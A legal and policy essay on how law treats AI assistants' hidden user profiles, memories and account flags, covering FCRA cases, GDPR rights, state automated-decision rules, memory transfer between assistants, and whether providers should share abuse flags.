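A pending case, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, will test whether an AI company that scores people for employers is a reporting agency. Job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring company Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026 and seek to represent other applicants. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

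According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold scored each applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", using information that included inferences about personality and behaviour. They also allege that employers often discarded low-scoring applicants before anyone had read their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the system labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", which are similar to the traits in some memory entries.

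The parties dispute where the information came from. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered social media profiles, location data and records of people's internet activity, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform runs on data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", in a statement quoted in Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*.

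In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it makes software employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA doesn't regulate such software. *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) gives this argument some support. In that case, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that licensing software that lenders used to assess borrowers did not by itself make the mortgage company Fannie Mae a reporting agency. The court reasoned that the lenders assembled and evaluated the information.

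Eightfold's position would be strong if it only processed application forms that the employer already had, but much weaker if it added data about the applicants from elsewhere, because the employer would then be getting new information about them from an outside company. An AI agent that searches the web for facts about a job or rental applicant would raise the same problem.

The case moved from state to federal court, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as undecided on 1 October. The plaintiffs are now less likely to get help from a federal agency. According to FindLaw, the CFPB issued guidance in 2024 that applied the FCRA to third-party information used by employers, but withdrew it in May 2025.

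If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, failing to follow the required procedures is itself a violation, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that the scores are biased or even wrong. A wilful violation can cost between $100 and $1,000 per person, which would come to between $10 million and $100 million for a class of 100,000 applicants.

Another case against a hiring-software company, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on discrimination law, so it doesn't depend on the definition of a consumer report. Mills reports that in June 2026 a judge allowed most of the claims to continue. An assistant provider could fall outside the FCRA and still face a claim that its scores disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability.

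### TransUnion v. Ramirez

Even when the FCRA clearly applies, a person whose file contains a serious error may be unable to sue for damages in federal court. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went with his wife to a Nissan dealership in California to buy a car. The dealer bought his credit report from TransUnion. It carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of people American businesses may not deal with, including suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A salesman refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it in her own name.

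TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez asked for his file the next day. The company sent him a copy without the alert and told him about the match in a separate letter. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a family holiday in Mexico.

He then sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such an alert during the first seven months of 2011. TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses in that period. For the other 6,332, the alert stayed in the company's system. A jury awarded every class member the same amount, for a total of more than $60 million. An appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

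In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people could sue over the false alert. Federal courts can hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete harm, and the majority did not consider TransUnion's breach of the law enough by itself. It compared the alert to a defamatory letter, which harms a person's reputation when someone else reads it but not while it stays in the writer's desk drawer.

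The plaintiffs also argued that TransUnion might have sent the alerts on the other 6,332 people later. The majority answered that a risk of future harm could justify an order to prevent it, but could justify damages only if the risk had come true or had caused some other injury. Most of the 6,332 people had apparently not known about the alerts, so they could not have worried about them. The court allowed only Ramirez to sue on the separate claims that TransUnion had sent its letters to the class in a confusing format.

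Justice Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Her objection is a good one, because a credit file is meant to be sent out, unlike a letter its writer may never have meant to send. Justice Thomas, also dissenting, noted that the ruling might not help TransUnion much, because state courts have their own rules about who can sue and could still hear the claims.

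The desk drawer comparison fits some errors in an assistant's profile. If ChatGPT's memory wrongly records that Maya is often late with the rent, and the entry never affects an answer or reaches anyone else, she would probably have no claim for damages in federal court. Showing that an OpenAI employee or the model had read the entry wouldn't help her, since the majority remarked that courts had not traditionally treated disclosure within a company as publication.

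But unlike someone who writes a letter and leaves it in a drawer, a provider acts on what it records. Suppose a false flag causes OpenAI to suspend a freelance security tester for a week, and she loses a contract worth $5,000. She has suffered a concrete harm even though no third party saw the flag. She would have difficulty finding a law that OpenAI had broken, since the FCRA would not cover its use of its own notes. She might argue that OpenAI had breached its contract with her, but a provider's terms usually give it wide power to restrict accounts.

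She would also have to show that the flag caused the loss. The 1,853 class members could point to reports that TransUnion had sent, and a salesman had explained the problem to Ramirez. Someone who gets worse answers because of a hidden note may never learn enough to sue. The ruling therefore protects a provider most when users are least able to discover the error, although the judges were addressing the limits of federal courts, not hidden profiles.

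### Why European law covers internal profiles

The GDPR applies when a company processes personal data, even if it never shares the data. An assistant provider must have a legal basis for storing a note about a European user, keep the note accurate, and respond to requests for access and correction. The restricted user, who has no claim under the FCRA, could therefore challenge the same flag under European law. Loomba and Leong describe a user who asks for a bakery that would suit a friend. The assistant then concludes that the user is no longer allergic to gluten. They treat this as an accuracy problem under the GDPR, although the false entry never leaves the provider.

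Article 22 sets stricter rules for fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), the CJEU considered whether these rules apply to a company that supplies a score but leaves the decision to someone else. A bank had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

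The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court still had to determine how heavily the bank relied on the score and whether German law authorised SCHUFA's practice.

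The Second Circuit took nearly the opposite approach in the case about CoreLogic's tenant-screening reports. It cleared the company of discrimination because the landlord had chosen the criteria and made the decision. The two courts applied different laws, but under the European ruling a screening company can be responsible for a decision that its customer formally makes. The European approach fits the evidence that landlords tend to follow the recommendations they receive.

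An AI provider that sent a landlord a score for a rental applicant would probably be making a decision under Article 22 if the landlord nearly always followed its scores. A merchant's refusal to sell someone a keyboard would be less likely to count, even if the merchant relied entirely on the provider's score, because the effect on the person is small.

### Automated decisions in California and Colorado

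Some American states are moving closer to the European approach by regulating the decision instead of the sale of a report. California's privacy law already gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal information, as Loomba and Leong note. The state's privacy agency also completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, a business covered by the law must tell people before it uses automated decision technology for a significant decision about them. It must also explain on request how the technology reached the result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. For example, it doesn't have to offer an opt-out if the person can appeal to a human with the power to change the decision.

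Significant decisions are those about financial services, housing, education, jobs and health care. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so they would not cover a landlord who really considers an agent's file before choosing a tenant. The list does not include restricting someone's ChatGPT account, and the rules expressly exclude advertising. California's privacy law also largely exempts information that the FCRA already regulates, so many tenant-screening reports would remain under the federal rules.

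Another California bill, SB 947, would stop employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers would have to verify the system's result with other evidence, such as the employee's work. Workers would receive a notice describing the data used and how to reach a human reviewer. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2026, and on 1 October Mills described it as awaiting the governor's signature. If an employer used a profile from a workplace assistant to discipline someone, this bill would be more relevant than the FCRA, because the profile would come from the employer's own account.

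In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law covering AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance, even if a human made the final choice. After a decision against someone, the business would have had to give its reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A rental applicant could have used these rights without proving that anyone was a reporting agency.

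The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court, arguing among other things that it violated the First Amendment, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that on 24 April xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the judge to suspend the proceedings because the legislature might replace or amend the law before it took effect. Three days later the judge agreed and barred enforcement until he had ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction.

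## Taking a record from one assistant to another

A provider can send a user's record to the police or a court without her agreement, but if she wants another assistant to have it, she usually has to transfer it herself. In 2026, people mostly do this by copying and pasting.

### Copying memory by prompt

Suppose Maya wants to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives her a prompt she can paste into ChatGPT to request every stored memory and anything else it has learned about her, with dates where available and in her own words where possible. She copies ChatGPT's answer into a text box in Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. To leave Claude, she can ask it to write out its memories verbatim, then save the answer.

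Willison (2026) pointed out on 1 March that Anthropic's import feature "is a prompt". Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems don't communicate. ChatGPT's model writes the list, so it can omit or garble entries. Rehberger, for example, found it moving items between sections. Anthropic's prompt ends with a request to confirm that the list is complete, but that confirmation could also be wrong.

Google added a similar feature to its assistant, Gemini, later that month (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Anthropic tells the old assistant not to summarise or group anything, while Google tells it to "sum up what you know about me", according to the prompt quoted by DeepakNess in *Gemini introduces import memory and chats feature*. Maya's ChatGPT account could therefore produce different records of her depending on which assistant she was moving to.

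Gemini also accepts a user's full chat history as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the company uses imported chats to improve its services, which includes training its models. The same page lists the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces it in the UK, so the help page may be out of date.

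OpenAI's memory help page describes no import tool, and the *ChatGPT release notes* list none between mid-May and the end of October 2026. A user can still paste in text and ask ChatGPT to remember it. "Sign in with ChatGPT" shares the user's name, email address and profile picture with other companies, but not ChatGPT's memory of the user. Two ChatGPT accounts on the same phone also keep separate memories.

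### What stays behind

Anthropic's prompt lists instructions, personal details, projects, tools, preferences and "any other stored context". It doesn't mention account flags, safety summaries or predicted ages, and ChatGPT probably couldn't list the flags on a user's account anyway, because OpenAI keeps them in separate systems. A user who is subject to account-level checks at OpenAI therefore appears to start without them at Claude. A security tester who has passed OpenAI's identity check also has to show again that she can be trusted, and someone in crisis loses whatever protection a safety summary gave.

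Chat history may be an exception. If a user uploads old conversations to Gemini, the upload includes any messages that led to a flag. Google uses imported chats "to protect Google, our users and the public". It doesn't explain whether its safety systems check them, but those systems could assess the user separately based on the same messages.

Some memory is lost in the transfer. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. The ban on Claude storing criminal history presumably applies to imported text too.

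An entry that is carried over can look more certain than before. Anthropic's prompt includes a request for the date of each entry, but not for whether the user said it or the old assistant inferred it. If ChatGPT had inferred "User is often late paying rent," the entry would look in Claude like something Maya had stated. If she later corrected it in ChatGPT, Claude's copy would stay the same.

Claude also can't verify whether Maya edited the list before pasting it, because the text has no signature and Claude has no original to compare it with. She could delete the line about rent, or add that she is a nurse. Anthropic suggests changing the prompt to leave out sensitive information. Such edits hardly matter for ordinary memory, since users can tell an assistant whatever they like. But an assistant shouldn't relax a safeguard more for an imported claim than for the same claim typed into a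 chat.

OpenAI could fix part of this with a digital signature, a code that it would calculate from the text and a secret key. If Maya changed a word, Claude's software would find that the code no longer matched. The signature would prove that OpenAI had issued the text, but not that the text was true. And if OpenAI signed each entry separately, Maya could still leave out the ones she disliked.

Users who want to move only some of their chats can try Selective Memory, a free tool from the Center for Democracy & Technology. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), it searches an exported ChatGPT or Claude file for conversations that may be sensitive, and the user decides what to keep or redact. It runs on the user's own device but requires some technical skill to install. The article also warns that the exported file could itself put users at risk, for example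 at a checkpoint in a conflict zone, because it is a readable record of everything they have told an AI.

### What European law lets people move

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company and to pass it to another company. They can have the first company send it directly where technically feasible. The right covers only data processed by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract.

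In guidelines they revised in 2017, the EU's data-protection regulators read the word "provided" as covering what people enter themselves and what a company observes as they use its service, such as their search history or location. They excluded what the company infers from that data. Their examples include a profile created to assign a credit score.

On this reading, Maya could move her message about the rent and a log of when she used ChatGPT, but not the conclusion that she tends to fall behind on bills. Her predicted age category and any account flag are also conclusions, so she couldn't move those either. The provider may also keep flags on a different legal basis, such as its interest in preventing misuse, and that alone would put them outside Article 20. She could still request a copy of these records under the right of access, but the provider wouldn't have to help her move them.

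Copying and pasting can go further than the law because the old assistant may include its inferences. The law does provide for direct transfers between providers, but Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that these remain rare and says it is hard to imagine that technical feasibility is still a plausible barrier. Article 20 also doesn't oblige the new provider to accept the data. Bird, Collins and colleagues, lawyers at Freshfields, write that portability rights "generally do not play a major role in practice".

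*Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists poor usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services as barriers. The lack of trust is partly reasonable, since a provider that sent a user's chats directly to a careless or fraudulent company would help expose that user. For this reason, the Data Transfer Initiative has been piloting a registry that vets recipients.

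### The Stanford proposal

In March 2026, a workshop at Stanford proposed a memory that the user would control and several assistants could consult. The university's AI institute organised the workshop with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) sets out what a standard should specify, but does not provide a finished format. Each entry would be readable text with a source, date, category and confidence level. The system would keep facts the user had declared separate from inferences, which the user could see and correct.

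An assistant would request what it needed for a task, and software would check the user's permissions, return only the relevant entries rather than the whole profile, and log the access. In one example, a pupil called Alice switches maths apps and lets the new one read only her maths record, which contains her scores of 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. The new app then adds her later progress to the same record.

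Maya's entry might become "May have trouble paying rent", labelled as a low-confidence inference from one message in May. A new assistant would then have good reason to ask her about it before relying on it.

The labels would be only as reliable as the person or system that filled them in, and models are unreliable judges of their own inferences. Even a "confirmed" label doesn't guarantee accuracy, as another sample in the proposal shows. This sample, a child's vaccination record, was last updated in February 2026 but lists a flu vaccination from October 2026. That is probably a typing error, but a clinic's software might not detect it. Stanford HAI warns that inaccuracies could spread from system to system, and leaves open who would be responsible for correcting them.

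The proposal also does not cover account flags. Alice has a reason to show her new tutor a low score, because it will get her more help with word problems, but a user has no such reason to show a new provider a misuse flag.

### One report for several landlords

Credit bureaus avoid this problem because lenders report defaults without the borrower's agreement. Colorado gives rental applicants more control. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Portable Screening Report For Residential Leases* (2023), landlords must accept a portable tenant-screening report except in certain circumstances. The report must verify the applicant's employment and income and include their rental, credit and criminal history. A landlord can require that a reporting agency prepared it within the previous 30 days, at the applicant's request and expense.

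The main benefit of a portable tenant screening report is that the applicant pays for it only once. Suppose a report cost $40. Someone applying for five flats would save $160. One vendor lets renters share a report with up to 150 landlords over 30 days, according to a press release, Times of San Diego's *Launch of Portable Tenant Screening Reports in Colorado*. The release also says that a landlord who breaks Colorado's law on these reports faces a $2,500 penalty plus legal costs, unless they fix the violation within seven days of being notified.

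At first, a landlord could insist on getting the report through the agency or a third-party website, which made the report hard for the applicant to alter. Colorado repealed that provision in 2025 (Plural, *HB 25-1236*, 2025). A landlord may now receive the report from the applicant, much as Claude receives pasted text. But *Colorado Portable Rental Applications*, a guide by the law firm Robinson & Henry, says landlords can still reject a fake, and a suspicious landlord could presumably contact the issuing agency.

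There is little evidence of how much renters use these reports. JDP, a screening company, wrote that no provider had built one specifically for the Colorado law, but the vendor behind the press release now offers one. Neither source gives user numbers, and a press release is weak evidence of demand.

A rental applicant with a bad record gains little by withholding a portable report, since the landlord can order a separate one. But an assistant provider cannot order a report on a new user who imports nothing.

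### Moving ratings between online platforms

Online marketplaces dealt with transferring users' reputations long before AI assistants did. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick et al., 2000) recounts that Amazon once let its users import their ratings from eBay, but stopped after eBay objected that the ratings were its property. An AI provider might similarly resist giving a competitor a record that took years to build.

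Imported ratings also don't always help the person who imports them. *In Stars We Trust* (Hesse, Teubner and Adam, 2022) reports an online experiment that combined a seller's rating on one platform with a rating from another. The imported rating could raise or lower trust in the seller, depending on the scores.

Ratings may also mean less in a new setting. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets* (2016), Kokkodis and Ipeirotis analysed more than a million jobs on oDesk, a site for freelancers. They took account of the kind of work each earlier rating was for, and predicted workers' performance up to 25% better than simpler methods did. The study covered a single platform, and the problem is probably harder between platforms. A clean record on programming at OpenAI, for example, might be a poor guide to how the same person would use Anthropic's help with biology.

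### How a choice to disclose can become an obligation

Even if users could choose whether to bring a record, they might feel pressure to bring it. The law professor Scott Peppet described how such pressure arises in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), drawing on economic theory about why sellers reveal the quality of their goods.

Suppose every user has a conduct score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common. A new provider treats anyone who doesn't show a score as having the average score of the people who stay silent. At first that average is 50, so everyone above 50 gains by disclosing. Once they do, only people between 0 and 50 are silent, and their average is 25. A user with a score of 30 might prefer to keep it private, but now she is better off showing it.

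| Round | Average score of silent users | Who then gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | Everyone above 50 |
| 1 | 25 | Those between 25 and 50 |
| 2 | 12.5 | Those between 12.5 and 25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | Those between 6.25 and 12.5 |

The average halves each round, so after *n* rounds it is 50/2^*n*. In the end, only people with a score of zero have nothing to gain by disclosing.

The argument requires verifiable scores, and the provider can't verify a pasted memory. If users can edit their scores, everyone can claim 100, and the provider learns nothing. Digital signatures would let the provider verify imported records, but that could also make it harder for users to refuse to show them.

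Users also have to know their own scores, but most can't see the flags on their accounts, so they can't tell whether disclosing their records would help them.

The provider must also have reason to treat silence as a bad sign. Many new users will have nothing to import because they have never used an assistant or have used only temporary chats. Suppose a quarter of users can't disclose a score for these reasons, and that their conduct is no better or worse than anyone else's. The process then stops when silent users have an average score of 33. In general, if a share *q* of users can't disclose, it stops at 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*). If only 1% can't disclose, it stops at about 9, so staying silent protects users much less once nearly everyone has a record.

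Disclosure also takes effort and reduces privacy. If each user considers this as bad as losing 10 points, and everyone is able to disclose, those who score below 20 will stay silent. Finally, the new provider has to reward a good record. At the moment, Anthropic and Google advertise imports as a way to avoid starting from scratch, not as a way to earn fewer safety checks.

Peppet's argument fits age checks better. Adults can prove their age fairly easily, and they get the full version of ChatGPT in return. In the earlier invented example, 100 of every 1,000 accounts belonged to minors. If half of the 900 adults proved their age, minors would make up 18% of the unverified accounts, up from 10%. A provider could then justify being more suspicious of an adult who didn't want to send a selfie, although nothing about that adult had changed. OpenAI has not said that it reasons this way. The same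 pressure could affect security testers as more of them join its verification programme.

### Whether bad marks should follow a user

Since users won't volunteer their own bad marks, providers would have to share them with each other. The main argument for sharing is that a ban achieves little if the person can open an account with a competitor the same day. Someone using an assistant to build fake dating apps could move from one provider to the next, and each would have to discover the fraud independently.

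However, sharing would work less well than this suggests. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, so even the provider that had banned him didn't keep him out. A shared list would probably rely on details such as email addresses and phone numbers, which a determined abuser can change. An honest person flagged by mistake would be easier to catch, because she would have no reason to hide her identity.

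Sharing flags would also spread mistakes. Suppose Maya uses three assistants, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging her, independently of the others. Without sharing, the chance that all three flag her is one in a million. If every provider accepted the others' flags, it would be about 3%, because a mistake by any one of them would flag her on all three. Real detectors' mistakes are correlated, which would narrow the gap, but she would still lose the option of moving to a provider that had not misjudged her. Providers would also have to match accounts across companies, and could attach one person's flag to someone else's account, as credit agencies do with credit records. A correction would have to reach every company that had received the flag.

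Technology companies already share some signals about child abuse through Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. Online platforms use it to exchange information such as the usernames and email addresses of accounts that broke their rules on child sexual exploitation. The group describes these signals as clues, not proof, so each company is supposed to do its own investigation before acting.

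That is a more sensible model for assistants than a shared credit file. Providers could limit sharing to severe abuse that a person has confirmed, attach the evidence and an expiry date, and require the recipient to make its own decision. They should also tell the user, unless that would endanger someone, and pass on any correction. An ordinary cybersecurity flag wouldn't qualify, because it may have been triggered by legitimate security testing.
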